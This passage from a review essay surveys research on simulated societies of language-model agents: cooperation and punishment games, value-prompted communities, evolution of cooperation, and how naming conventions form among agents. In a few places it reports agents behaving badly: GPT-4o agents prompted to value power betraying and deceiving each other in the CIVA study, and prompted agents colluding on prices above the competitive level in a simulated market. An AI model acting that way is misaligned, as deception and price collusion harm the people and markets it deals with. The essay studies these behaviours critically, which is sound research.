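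Those answers are only statements of intent. In a second study, participants watched one player divide $30 with another, and could give up part of a $10 reward to wipe out the first player's earnings. People punished less often when the split was fairer or punishment cost more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o came closest to this pattern, but punished very unfair splits more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 punished unfairness at almost any price, and Qwen2.5 seldom punished at all.

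In the final ProSim study, some agents received less recognition than others for the same good deed, or carried a heavier burden. Willingness to help fell by 25% to 32% with unequal recognition and by 19% to 23% with unequal burdens. In a network where 20% of GPT-4o agents began with an unfair burden, the decline spread to agents that had only observed their neighbours' choices. No people took part, so the study does not show that the effects of unfairness spread this way in human groups.

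### Does better reasoning make agents selfish?

As in SanctSim, reasoning models cooperated less in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026). The study used a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds, and compared the models with 112 people from an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger. GPT-4o cooperated in 97% of first moves, and people in 30%. After a cooperative first move, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time and people 31%. People also responded to changes in the payoffs, while GPT-4o barely did. Two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated. People fell between the two kinds of model, so neither is a good substitute for them in this game.

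Payoff-seeking would explain what the reasoning models did, because these were single games with no later rounds, and a second mover always earns more by defecting. If payoff-seeking is the cause, reasoning should help where restraint pays, and Rehm found some evidence that it does. He ran the same eight models with extended reasoning on and off in the lake that could feed only four agents. Reasoning raised the share of runs that reached the end without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. But members were removed in all 11 successful runs, and one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, did much worse with reasoning on. Starting the agents with a shared reserve of 100 tons also produced 11 successful runs, and all five agents remained in 10 of them.

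Models that can calculate the right catch may still exhaust the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested 11 models in a shared-resource game where some agents have power over others. The reasoning model o3 did well in the game and on separate tests of the skills it requires. Others, including o4-mini, scored almost perfectly on several of those tests but ran out of resources sooner.

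The goal stated in the prompt could also affect behaviour, but it cannot explain the gap that Lu and colleagues found, because they gave GPT-4o and the reasoning models the same tasks. GPT-4o still cooperated at a high rate when its prompt described it as purely self-interested. Rehm's ballot notes changed behaviour far more, so the effect of a stated goal seems to depend on the model and the decision.

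Differences in training are a more likely explanation. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) placed 225 agents in nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 each. Residents were happiest in a half-full neighbourhood, so the best outcome for everyone was 25 in each. But a neighbourhood scored 0.9 at 60% of capacity and only 0.8 at 40%, so an agent could gain by moving from a sparser neighbourhood to a more crowded one, even if total welfare fell. The researchers prompted agents to consider both their own satisfaction and everyone's.

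More than half of o3-mini's actions were egoistic, meaning that they lowered total welfare without making the agent worse off. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which are also reasoning models, made mostly altruistic choices, which raised total welfare while leaving the agent no better off or making it worse off. These two models reached the best possible outcome, while o1-mini and o3-mini reached 86% of it. Reasoning alone therefore does not make agents selfish. The selfish reasoning models in both this study and Lu and colleagues' were small OpenAI models.

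A public message board raised o1-mini's result to 93% but barely changed o3-mini's. Li and colleagues suggest that models that start out selfish and respond to social pressure are better for simulating people. They did not test any people, so this is still a guess.

### Giving agents different values

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used prompts to change agents' values and study the effects in CIVA, a simulated community of 25 GPT-4o agents. Each experiment strengthened or removed one of ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Every day, each agent chose one of three factories, received an equal share of its output, and used up about one unit of resources to stay alive. Agents could also give resources away or attack each other.

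Removing benevolence, which is concern for the welfare of those around you, quickly led to collapse. Results worsened abruptly when about a quarter of the agents lacked it. Emphasising power went with more betrayal and deception. Less intuitively, removing respect for tradition helped the population, and benevolence went with more flattery as well as more sharing.

CIVA is designed to make survival difficult. Under its production formula, agents spread evenly across the three factories would produce only about 17 of the roughly 25 units they need each day. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes cooperation unusually important. Agents whose prompts tell them not to value others may also attack simply because they are following instructions. The study did not compare the agents with people, and it used another model, GPT-5, to identify the betrayals and deceptions.

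Lu and colleagues changed the model itself. They trained one copy of GPT-4o to be selfish and another to be moral, using 400 worked examples of the prisoner's dilemma for each. The selfish copy learned to maximise its expected payoff. The moral copy learned to maximise

$$(1-\kappa)\times\text{expected payoff}+\kappa\times\text{payoff if the other player did the same},$$

with $\kappa$ set at 0.5. The second term is a mathematical version of "What if everybody did that?" Take the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the first section, and suppose the agent expects the other player to cooperate half the time. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.5 and defecting 3, so a selfish agent defects. If both players did the same, cooperating would pay 3 and defecting 1. The moral agent averages the two figures, gets 2.25 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, and cooperates.

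After training, the moral copy responded to cooperation by cooperating 89% of the time, and the selfish copy never did. The training carried over poorly to other games. In a trust game, the selfish copy returned money 55% of the time, although keeping it always paid more. In the most unequal ultimatum game, the selfish copy rejected every offer, although accepting would have earned it 15 points instead of 10.

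The two copies could also make the same moral judgment but differ in what they said they would do. Both copies and the original GPT-4o said that a self-driving car should always sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians. In the human study that Lu and colleagues used for comparison, 74% to 79% of people agreed. But the selfish copy became less willing to buy such a car when a family member would be riding in it, while the moral copy's answer stayed the same.

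In a simulated market with two sellers, a prompt that encouraged collusion led all three versions to charge more than the competitive price. The moral copy charged the least. The original GPT-4o, which had been very cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, charged the most, close to the monopoly price.

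## Can simulations explain how moral behaviour evolves and spreads?

People often help others even when it leaves them worse off. This is puzzling because natural selection favours traits that help their bearers survive and reproduce. Researchers have several explanations. In kin selection, helping relatives spreads the genes they share with the helper. In reciprocity, helping benefits the helper because the recipient, or somebody who hears about it, helps in return. In cultural group selection, groups with stronger cooperative norms outcompete other groups.

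Agent simulations have added some hypotheses to this list. We can learn much less from them about where morality came from, because every agent runs on a model already trained on modern moral writing.

### A band of hunter-gatherers

The most direct attempt is a simulation of prehistoric life that Ziheng, Tang and colleagues describe in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) and, with some changes, in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (2026). It begins with eight agents running on GPT-5-mini, two of each moral type. The persona states the type:

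- Universal agents care about everyone and never rob or fight, even when others exploit them.
- Reciprocal agents help those who treat them fairly in return.
- Kin-focused agents care only about relatives and may rob or kill anyone else.
- Selfish agents care only about themselves. They want as many children as possible but do nothing to raise them.

Agents have health points, which fall over time. An agent can hold up to 40 points, and dies when it runs out or turns 20. A plant restores 3 points without risk. An animal yields about 13, but an agent that attacks one and fails loses 4. About four agents must hunt together to have a 90% chance of killing an animal in one round, and the agent that strikes the last blow gets all the food unless it chooses to share. Agents can also send messages, give points away, rob and fight.

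An agent older than 4 with at least 12 points can have a child without a partner. Giving birth uses 10 of the parent's points. The child starts with 3, so it usually needs feeding to survive. Children inherit their parent's moral type without mutation, so a type that dies out never comes back.

Each agent sees the others' ages, health and (in most settings) moral types, plus the last 15 steps of events that involved it. It forgets older events unless it records them in its long-term memory, a form with fixed headings. There the agent notes whether the winner of a hunt shared the food fairly, whether the winner was a free-rider, and how it plans to retaliate. In the standard setting, two rounds of talking and sharing come before each round of hunting, gathering or giving birth.

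Ziheng and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times, for up to 80 steps, four times the maximum lifespan. The table shows how many runs ended with at least one agent of each type alive.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of talk instead of two | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
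| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Kin-focused agents did best in the standard setting. They accepted help from universal agents, spent their surplus on children, and could live off cooperation within the family once the family was large enough. They died out in every run when food was scarce or agents could talk less. According to Ziheng and colleagues, kin-focused agents required a firm commitment from partners before joining a hunt, and one round of talk was often too short to get it. When food was scarce, other agents avoided them.

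The fall in survival from six of eight runs to none of eight is hard to explain by chance. If the setting made no difference, all six survivals would occur in the standard runs only about once in 290 tries. The evidence for most other differences in the table is much weaker. Universal agents survived in all four runs with hidden types and in half of the standard runs, but if the same number of survivals were spread at random across these runs, the agents would still survive all four hidden-type runs about 14% of the time.

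Ziheng and colleagues conclude that cooperation is the main driver of survival and that selection works strongly against selfishness in every setting. The totals roughly fit this conclusion. Universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. But reciprocal agents did no better than selfish ones in the standard setting, and selfish agents outlasted kin-focused ones when food was scarce or there was less talk.

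The selfish type also has a handicap that real self-interest would not. Natural selection favours those who leave descendants, and a parent that abandons its children at 3 points is likely to leave few. Ziheng and colleagues designed it this way because a selfish agent that cared for its offspring would be hard to tell from a kin-focused one. The kin-focused type, which looks after its family and uses everybody else, is closer to the self-interest that makes morality puzzling. It won when food was plentiful, and it also came out ahead in the standard setting on two other models, in seven of eight runs on Qwen-3.5 and five of eight on Kimi-K2.5.

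### The cost of judging others, and fights among the selfish

Ziheng and colleagues think that moral judgment puts agents at a disadvantage, because working out whom to trust takes time from a short life and a mistake can drive away a good partner. Universal agents mostly avoid these problems, since they help everyone and do nothing that others could mistake for hostility. When the researchers hid the agents' moral types, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative neighbour for a selfish one, while universal agents survived every time.

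In *Why Are We Moral?*, Ziheng and colleagues say that universal agents also lead when communication is limited, but their table shows reciprocal agents ahead in that condition, by three runs to two. The evidence for this mechanism therefore comes mainly from the four runs with hidden types and the reasoning that agents wrote down as they played.

The other mechanism is "self-purging". When food was scarce, selfish agents attacked each other first, reasoning that another selfish agent was a competitor who would never help them. The 2026 version presents this as one of two central mechanisms, whereas *Why Are We Moral?* presents it as an additional observation and describes such killings as rare. The result isn't very surprising, because the selfish agents' persona includes an instruction to fight if necessary and the harness shows them who else is selfish. There are also only two selfish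 agents at the start, so one killing removes half of them.

### Copying success or copying someone admired

Moral behaviour can also spread within a lifetime, by imitation. In *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?*, Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked whether followers copy a role model because his behaviour works or because they identify with him. They adapted the hunter-gatherer simulation into a village with seven GPT-4o followers and a generous elder called Yuri. Every day for 30 days, the followers each made a plan, took one action, read a bulletin about what the others had done, rated Yuri and revised their own values.

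The researchers summarised those values in a score from −4 to 4. The score adds the value a follower places on alliances and sharing, and subtracts the value it places on exploitation and robbery. They then changed Yuri, or the followers' reflection on him, and ran each version three times. The table shows average scores for the first five days and the last five. The cooperative followers had universal, reciprocal or kin-focused personas.

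| Version | Selfish followers | Cooperative followers |
|---|---|---|
| Yuri's generosity succeeds | −0.16 to 0.88 | 0.26 to 0.90 |
| Yuri's generosity always fails | −0.65 to −0.60 | −0.62 to 0.73 |
| Yuri succeeds through gifts nobody can copy | −0.71 to −0.21 | −0.59 to 0.63 |
| No daily reflection on Yuri | −0.61 to −0.06 | −0.62 to 0.68 |

The final scores are safer to compare than the changes. Liao and colleagues list starting values that work out to −0.7 for every follower, so the scores of the successful Yuri's followers had either changed a lot within five days or started at a different value.

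Selfish followers hardly changed when generosity failed, which suggests that they were copying success. Liao and colleagues conclude this about followers in general, but it doesn't fit the cooperative ones, who ended at 0.73 even though Yuri's generosity never worked. They may have identified with him or moved towards their own personas. Scores rose only slightly in runs with no role model, which somewhat favours identification. No version weakened the followers' identification with Yuri while keeping his success the same, so the study tests the influence of success much better than that of identity.

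Yuri also succeeded largely because the researchers started him with 396 health points and each follower with 24. Followers therefore saw a generous agent thriving whether or not generosity was beneficial.

The scores measure what agents say they value, and the agents' behaviour changed less. With a successful Yuri, exploitation and robbery fell by about 65% overall. But Liao and colleagues report in an appendix that selfish followers still shared almost no food and exploited others far more than cooperative followers did, although the two groups' final scores were nearly identical.

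In another version, Yuri became a robber on day 15. Everyone's score dropped at first, then cooperative followers' scores recovered while selfish followers' scores kept falling. Adding a rival warlord lowered the scores of both groups. The researchers also replaced Yuri with a prophecy that a randomly chosen follower would lead the tribe to prosperity. The average rating of one chosen follower, who had a reciprocal persona, rose from about 7 out of 10 to above 9.5. This follower seems to have been admired without having achieved anything, although the prompt had practically told the others to admire whoever was chosen.

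The rise in scores under a successful Yuri also appeared with two other models and in groups of 12 and 17. In a survey, people facing a similar dilemma chose to cooperate more often when there was a cooperative role model.

### The donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tests whether agents without moral personas can build up cooperation by learning from earlier generations. Twelve agents running on the same model start with 10 units each, and each writes a one-sentence strategy. In every round, the harness pairs the agents at random and makes one of each pair the donor. The donor gives up as many units as it likes, and the recipient receives double that amount. The agents switch between the two roles from round to round, for 12 rounds, and never meet the same partner twice.

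A recipient therefore cannot repay its donor, so cooperation depends on indirect reciprocity, in which helping someone earns a reputation that leads others to help you. Donors see what share the recipient gave away in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round gave in the round before, and so on, going back up to three rounds.

Suppose agent A gives half of its 10 units to B. A now has 5 and B has 20, so together they hold 25 instead of 20. In the next round, B is a donor and meets C, who has also given away half and has 5 left. B can give 10, which leaves it with 10 and raises C to 25, or give nothing and keep all 20.

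B's best choice depends on its next donor. If a donor with 25 units gives half, but only to agents that were generous, a generous B goes from 10 units to 35 and a stingy B stays at 20. If the donor gives half regardless of B's past behaviour, a stingy B reaches 45. B therefore does better by being stingy unless donors give less to stingy agents.

All the agents finish with 10 units if nobody ever gives, and with an average of 30,720 if everybody always gives everything. The richest six survive into the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write modified strategies for themselves. The process runs for ten generations.

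Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times for each of three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average wealth rose over the generations, Gemini 1.5 Flash's changed little, and GPT-4o's fell. One GPT-4o strategy from the first generation opened with a gift of 20%, and one from the tenth opened with 6%.

Only three of the five Claude runs succeeded. In those, first-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society has to start above some threshold of generosity to avoid sliding into mutual defection. Five runs are too few to confirm that such a threshold exists or to locate it.

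In a second experiment, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's average wealth went up, Gemini's fell sharply and GPT-4o's barely changed. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. Claude agents punished only a handful of times across all five runs, so the punishments themselves can't explain much of their gain. The threat of punishment may have been enough to raise their wealth, or the difference may be chance, since Claude's runs varied widely in both experiments.

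It is also unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. In six generations of its best run, the agents that survived had been more generous than the rest, but Vallinder and Hughes call this effect quite weak. They also noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had just read, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. If that pattern is real, much of the apparent evolution comes from each model's tendency to make a strategy more or less generous when rewriting it. Testing this would require placing new agents in a population that stays the same, which Vallinder and Hughes leave to later work.

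Information about third parties also affected cooperation. When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents.

### Learning from neighbours or voting on a rule

Passing on the strategies of the richest agents can backfire where agents share a resource. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues used a fishery like the one in GovSim but did not tell agents how their actions led to payoffs, so agents had to work this out from their catches. After fishing, agents could give up some of their payoff to punish one another, read how some of the others had done, and then propose and vote on a rule for the whole group. A run ended when the fish stock collapsed, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

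To find out what kept the fishery going, Gupta and colleagues switched off the vote, the news about other agents' results, or both, in three of their seven models. With neither, societies lasted 16.2 rounds on average. They lasted only 17.6 rounds with the news alone, but 27.1 with voting alone. When agents started with selfish norms, societies with voting alone lasted 38.2 rounds. The researchers explain that agents may imitate short-term winners, who in a fishery can be the ones overfishing.

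The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o societies lasted 16.7 rounds, while the others lasted 32.3. In the full version with fast-growing fish, DeepSeek-R1 societies often reached the 50-round limit. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 societies lasted around 30 rounds, largely regardless of whether their agents began with altruistic or selfish norms.

Gupta and colleagues checked their simulated fishery against findings about people, such as the decline in cooperation when punishment ends. The agents in that check followed simple rules and directly copied the strategies of richer neighbours. Language model agents only read about their neighbours' results and draw their own conclusions, so the check provides little evidence about whether they learn from one another as people do.

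### Have the agents' morals evolved?

An evolutionary explanation of a trait has to begin with a population that lacks it. In the donor game, one of Claude's first-generation strategies was to start by giving 40% and then match the average of the recent gifts in the recipient's chain. This was already indirect reciprocity, before any selection had taken place. The strategies became more generous and elaborate in later generations, but the idea of reciprocating came from the model's training.

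Memorisation may contribute as well. Vallinder and Hughes note that some games may be over-represented in a particular model's training data. They are interested in what happens when companies deploy many AI agents, and do not present their experiment as a model of people. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs partly because agents in a familiar game may repeat cooperation learned in training instead of reasoning their way to it. Even so, their agents' final norms resembled those of other models from the same developer, and the choice of model made more difference than whether agents started with altruistic or selfish norms.

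The prompts also contain moral content. In the hunter-gatherer simulation, the universal persona includes the words "fair", "compassionate" and "trustworthy", and the reciprocal persona specifies which types to treat as allies. In the role-model study, Liao and colleagues told agents that exploiting and robbing are "morally questionable". Ziheng and colleagues tested two rewordings of their prompts. Another model, GPT-5, guessed each agent's type from its behaviour with 89% accuracy, and the rewordings lowered this by no more than 3 percentage points. This shows that agents reliably act out their personas, but not that the same types would survive under different wording.

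Ziheng and colleagues accept that individual agents follow instructions, but reply that no prompt specifies which type will come to dominate. This is fair, since the kin-focused persona includes nothing about the type dying out if agents lose a round of conversation. They present the method as a complement to mathematical models, which usually reduce people to fixed strategies. A researcher can vary how much agents remember, how long they can talk and whether they can recognise each other's character. Ziheng and colleagues also concede that the results are sensitive to these details, and that the method is better at suggesting hypotheses than at giving definitive answers.

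Simpler models can handle some of this, though. In a classic model of the donor game that Vallinder and Hughes describe, people help only those with a good enough reputation. This strategy holds out against free-riders if

$$qb > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of a gift, $b$ is its benefit to the recipient, and $q$ is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's reputation. When gifts double in value, donors must know the reputation more than half the time. In this model, free-riders gain when character is hard to judge. In the hunter-gatherer simulation, selfish agents died out in all four runs with hidden types.

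The disagreement would be worth pursuing, but the simulation doesn't allow children to differ in type from their parents. In the classic theory, once people who help everyone take over, free-riders can invade again. In the simulated band, free-riders can't return after the last selfish agent dies. Letting universal agents occasionally have a selfish child, over many more than four runs, would show whether universal helpers can survive the free-riders that the theory says should undo them.

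## How do shared conventions form among agents?

Following a convention usually involves no sacrifice, unlike helping others. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, and nobody gains by breaking the rule everyone else follows, but a population still has to settle on one side. Groups of agents can settle on a convention with nobody in charge. It is harder to establish how much of their agreement comes from adjusting to one another and how much comes from copies of the same model tending to make the same choice.

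### The naming game

Researchers study conventions with the naming game, in which players meet in pairs and try to call an object by the same name. A pair gets a reward for matching and a penalty for failing to match. Players get no extra reward if the whole group agrees, and they don't know how large the group is.

In the standard mathematical model, each player starts with an empty list of names. In each pairing, one player says a name, chosen at random from their list or invented if the list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both players delete all their other names. Otherwise the listener adds it. The table shows how four players could settle on a name in six pairings, with each player's list after every pairing.

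| Pairing | Name spoken | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speaks to B | Kim | Kim | Kim | – | – |
| C speaks to D | Lee | Kim | Kim | Lee | Lee |
| B speaks to C | Kim | Kim | Kim | Lee, Kim | Lee |
| A speaks to C | Kim (match) | Kim | Kim | Kim | Lee |
| C speaks to D | Kim | Kim | Kim | Kim | Lee, Kim |
| B speaks to D | Kim (match) | Kim | Kim | Kim | Kim |

Kim won because B happened to speak in the third pairing. If C had spoken instead, Lee would have taken the lead and could have won. A name that gets slightly ahead comes up more often, so it matches more often, and each match erases competing names.

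### How people settle on a name

In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) had volunteers play the game online by naming a face in a photograph. Each player earned $0.50 when the two choices matched and lost $0.25 when they didn't. Players saw only their own choices and their partners'.

The outcome depended on who could meet whom. In groups of 24 where anybody could meet anybody, more than 60% of agents were using the same name by round 12, and all of them were by rounds 20 to 22. Groups of 48 also agreed, as did one group of 96. But when each agent played only with the same four neighbours, no common name emerged within 25 rounds, and the most popular name reached only a third of the group on average. Neighbours agreed quickly, but their name then stopped spreading because the next cluster had agreed on a different one. When anybody could meet anybody,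 early failures to agree with strangers stopped such clusters from forming.

Some names are already more popular than others, which might have made agreement easier. To check, Centola and Baronchelli ran versions in which players chose from ten names, listed in a different random order for each person. The results were indistinguishable from those of the other versions.

### How a minority overturns a convention

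Once everyone in a group uses the same name, anyone who uses a different one loses money. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a determined minority could change the name anyway in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They let ten groups, with 194 participants in all, each settle on a name, then added confederates who always used a new one.

Minorities that made up less than 25% of their group failed to spread the new name, and by the last round an average of only 6% of the other players were using it. In all five groups with minorities of 25% to 31%, most of the other players adopted it. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and in one pair of groups, one extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

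The researchers' model explains why the change is so sudden. In the model, people remember their last dozen or so pairings and use the name that would have worked best in them. If 15% of the group is committed to the new name, an ordinary player has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having encountered the new name in at least seven of the last twelve pairings. At 25%, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each player who switches, even briefly, makes the new name more common and further switches more likely.

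Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal threshold. In their model, a smaller minority can change the convention if people have shorter memories, but the minority must be somewhat larger if people are attached to the old convention.

### The game with agents

Baronchelli, who worked on both human experiments, later ran the game with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). The study used populations of 24 agents, paired at random. Each agent chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. The prompt showed the agent's last five interactions and described a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", without mentioning a wider population. The letters appeared in a new random order each time.

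All the agents in a population ran on the same model, which was Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Conventions formed with all four models. They were in place by round 15 with every model except Llama 2, the oldest, which was somewhat sooner than in the human groups. Llama 3 agents also reached agreement in populations of 200, and when they could choose from the whole alphabet.

With every model, some letters won more often than others, even though all were equally good. Some of these biases were visible from the start. When they could choose any letter of the alphabet, Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly chose A first, and their populations settled on A.

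Some populations favoured one convention even though their agents' first choices were balanced. When the only options were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. Yet all 40 Llama 3.1 populations settled on M. So did all 40 Llama 3 populations, although their agents initially chose M slightly less often than Q. Llama 2 populations settled on M in 36 of 40 runs. Claude populations split 26 to 14. If both options were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the evidence of a bias in Claude is weak.

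The bias comes from how agents react to a mixed record. Suppose a Llama 3.1 agent has failed to match its partner twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M. It plays M next 84.8% of the time. Without a bias, an agent that had played Q first and then M would choose Q just as often, but it does so only 45.1% of the time. Across the most likely histories, M's share rises to 56.3% by the third interaction, and later matches reinforce it.

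Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias and warn that tests on isolated agents can miss it. Their warning holds for tests that start with an empty memory. But the lopsided reaction belongs to the individual model, so a researcher could find it by showing one agent a range of histories. Interaction produces those histories and amplifies the result. Post-training cannot be the only cause, because a version of Llama 3.1 without post-training also developed a bias by the second interaction.

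### How many committed agents does it take?

To test how stable the conventions were, Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on M or Q and introduced agents that always played the other letter. These are the smallest numbers of committed agents that overturned the convention:

| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
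| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The figure is zero because Llama 3.1 populations that began in agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents. With three of the four models, it took more committed agents to overturn M, the letter their populations favoured. Researchers studying people asked how large a minority must be to overturn a convention, but among these agents the outcome depends at least as much on which letter the minority promotes as on its size.

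Claude's threshold is the closest to the human result. It equals the size of the largest committed minority that failed to change the convention among people. The resemblance may not mean much, because the threshold depends partly on memory. Centola and colleagues estimated that their participants drew on their last 9 to 13 interactions, whereas the harness gave most agents only their last five. Llama 3 agents had only their last three, which may help explain why so few committed agents could change their convention.

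Bin Tareaf repeated the test on smaller models, with minorities of 10% to 40%. A minority of 20% overturned the convention in two models, and five others required 30% or more. In two others, no minority tested overturned it. Agents can therefore have tipping points, as people do, but the human tipping point can't be reliably estimated from theirs.

### Did the agents already know the result?

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objects that the agents may be repeating their training data. That data probably includes research on coordination, so an agent might recognise the game and have already learned that repeating a successful choice is a good strategy and that groups end up agreeing. The agents' behaviour would then look the same as if they had worked out a convention for themselves.

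Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models recognise the game by showing the rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked what the set-up resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game, the family that includes the naming game, and recommended repeating the successful choice. They were worse at predicting the outcome, though many got it right. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that a convincing test would need a game the model has definitely never seen, or strict control over its training data.

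In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models seem to have recognised the wrong game. They asked several models whether the prompt described a single opponent or a whole population, and every answer was a single opponent. The advice for a two-player game is to stick with the first name that works. If agents followed it rigidly, different pairs would settle on different names and the population would never agree.

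In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that agents could not have used a memorised result to choose a letter, since the letters are equivalent. They add that agents following a fixed script would not give up an established convention, whereas the agents in the experiment did so when they faced enough committed agents. They accept that memorisation may spoil other experiments. In informal tests with the ultimatum game, most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

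Barrie and Törnberg also object that, after a match, the simulation's code cuts an agent's list of names down to the one that matched, which they say makes repetition trivial. Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that this rule is a standard part of the game, and that the real puzzle is how pairs using different names come to agree. Their data suggest that agents could still change names after a match. A Llama 3.1 agent that had matched on M and then met a partner playing Q switched to Q 84% of the time.

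The reply is persuasive against the idea that the agents were reproducing an outcome they already knew. It doesn't show where they learned to repeat what works and switch after a failure, and they could easily have picked this up from text. Flint Ashery and colleagues don't think the source matters, because by "emergent" they mean that local choices produced agreement across the group without central direction. They also say that they are not using the agents as substitutes for people. Barrie and Törnberg's objection is stronger against researchers who do, because agents that learned their habits from accounts of human coordination provide little independent evidence about how people coordinate.

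### Shuffling the names

Agents running on the same model may simply tend to pick the same name, which would be a more mundane explanation than either emergence or memorisation. Bin Tareaf's audit, SILICA, provides the best evidence on this, partly because its first result turned out to be misleading.

SILICA also used 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. It counted a convention as formed once at least 95% of the last 50 pairings had matched. Six models met this standard after 50 pairings, the earliest possible point. Bin Tareaf had full records for five of them, and in those, all of the first 20 pairings matched on the first name in the list, whereas agents choosing at random would have matched one time in ten. The agents seemed to have agreed without any negotiation.

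But every agent had seen the names in the same order, so Bin Tareaf reran the game with eight models, giving each agent its own random order. Seven still reached a convention in every run, though most took about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The five fast models now needed 75 to 129 pairings and settled on the same name as before. The eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, converged in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long. R1-Distill, a small reasoning model, was no slower but changed its convention from A to E.

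Much of the instant agreement had evidently come from the names' position on the list. The same name won again, which suggests a shared prior, a built-in tendency of the model to choose some names over others. This prior accounts for much of the result, but the delay suggests that agents also had to resolve some early mismatches, a modest form of negotiation.

Bin Tareaf notes that even with shuffled names, the agents were 2 to 28 times faster than the standard mathematical model, which took a median of 2,076 pairings. That model is an inconsistent benchmark, though, since the version that Flint Ashery and colleagues ran closely tracked their agents. People are a more useful comparison, and groups of 24 people needed 20 to 22 rounds, or roughly 250 pairings. The fast language models needed about a third to a half as many pairings.

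SILICA's findings don't transfer directly to the earlier study, which shuffled the letters from the start. The earlier study also left A, the letter with the strongest known prior, off its ten-letter list. SILICA's list evidently included A, since R1-Distill settled on it. In a Llama 3.1 run that Flint Ashery and colleagues plot, several letters were about equally popular before one took over. This looks much more like the human process than 20 straight matches do.

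Two other SILICA results bear on memorisation. Whether a model could name a game when asked did not predict how it behaved in it, which suggests that Barrie and Törnberg's questions may not reveal much about what agents do. Bin Tareaf also ran a version that rewarded agents for *not* matching. This did not reverse the finding, which Bin Tareaf counts as support for it. If this means the agents still converged, it counts against the method, because agents that match when they are rewarded for not matching are not coordinating to earn the reward.

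A population that mixed several models would be a good next test, since its members would be less likely to share the same prior. Flint Ashery and colleagues suggest such experiments as future work.

### Norms about enforcing norms

A convention is largely self-enforcing, because anyone who breaks it does worse. A norm against cheating is harder to maintain, since cheats gain from breaking it. Punishment can protect the norm, but it leaves the punisher worse off, so each member of a group would rather leave it to the others. In 1986 Robert Axelrod, who ran the prisoner's dilemma tournament, proposed solving this problem with a metanorm, under which members also punish anyone who lets a cheat go unpunished.

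Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, explored whether metanorms could emerge among agents that talk in ordinary language. Earlier studies had mostly let agents choose only between cooperating and defecting. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports that the agents did develop metanorms. But when prompts made agents very bold (ready to cheat) and very vengeful (ready to punish), two of ten runs ended with almost all agents cheating. In those runs, agents punished members who had punished cheats. Horiguchi and colleagues attribute this to agents judging that punishing cheats disrupted order.

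With only ten runs, the true rate of such breakdowns could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The experiment also doesn't show that the agents invented metanorms, just as the donor game didn't show that agents invented reciprocity. *In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that it is unsurprising for agents to enforce norms in a recognisably human way, because models learn from human text. It also argues that the results follow largely from the payoffs the experimenter chose, as older mathematical models without any language would predict. Where agents have no explicit payoffs, their instructions and training determine what they treat as at stake, and a payoff table can't predict which norms will arise.

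## What have negotiations between agents shown about negotiation theory?

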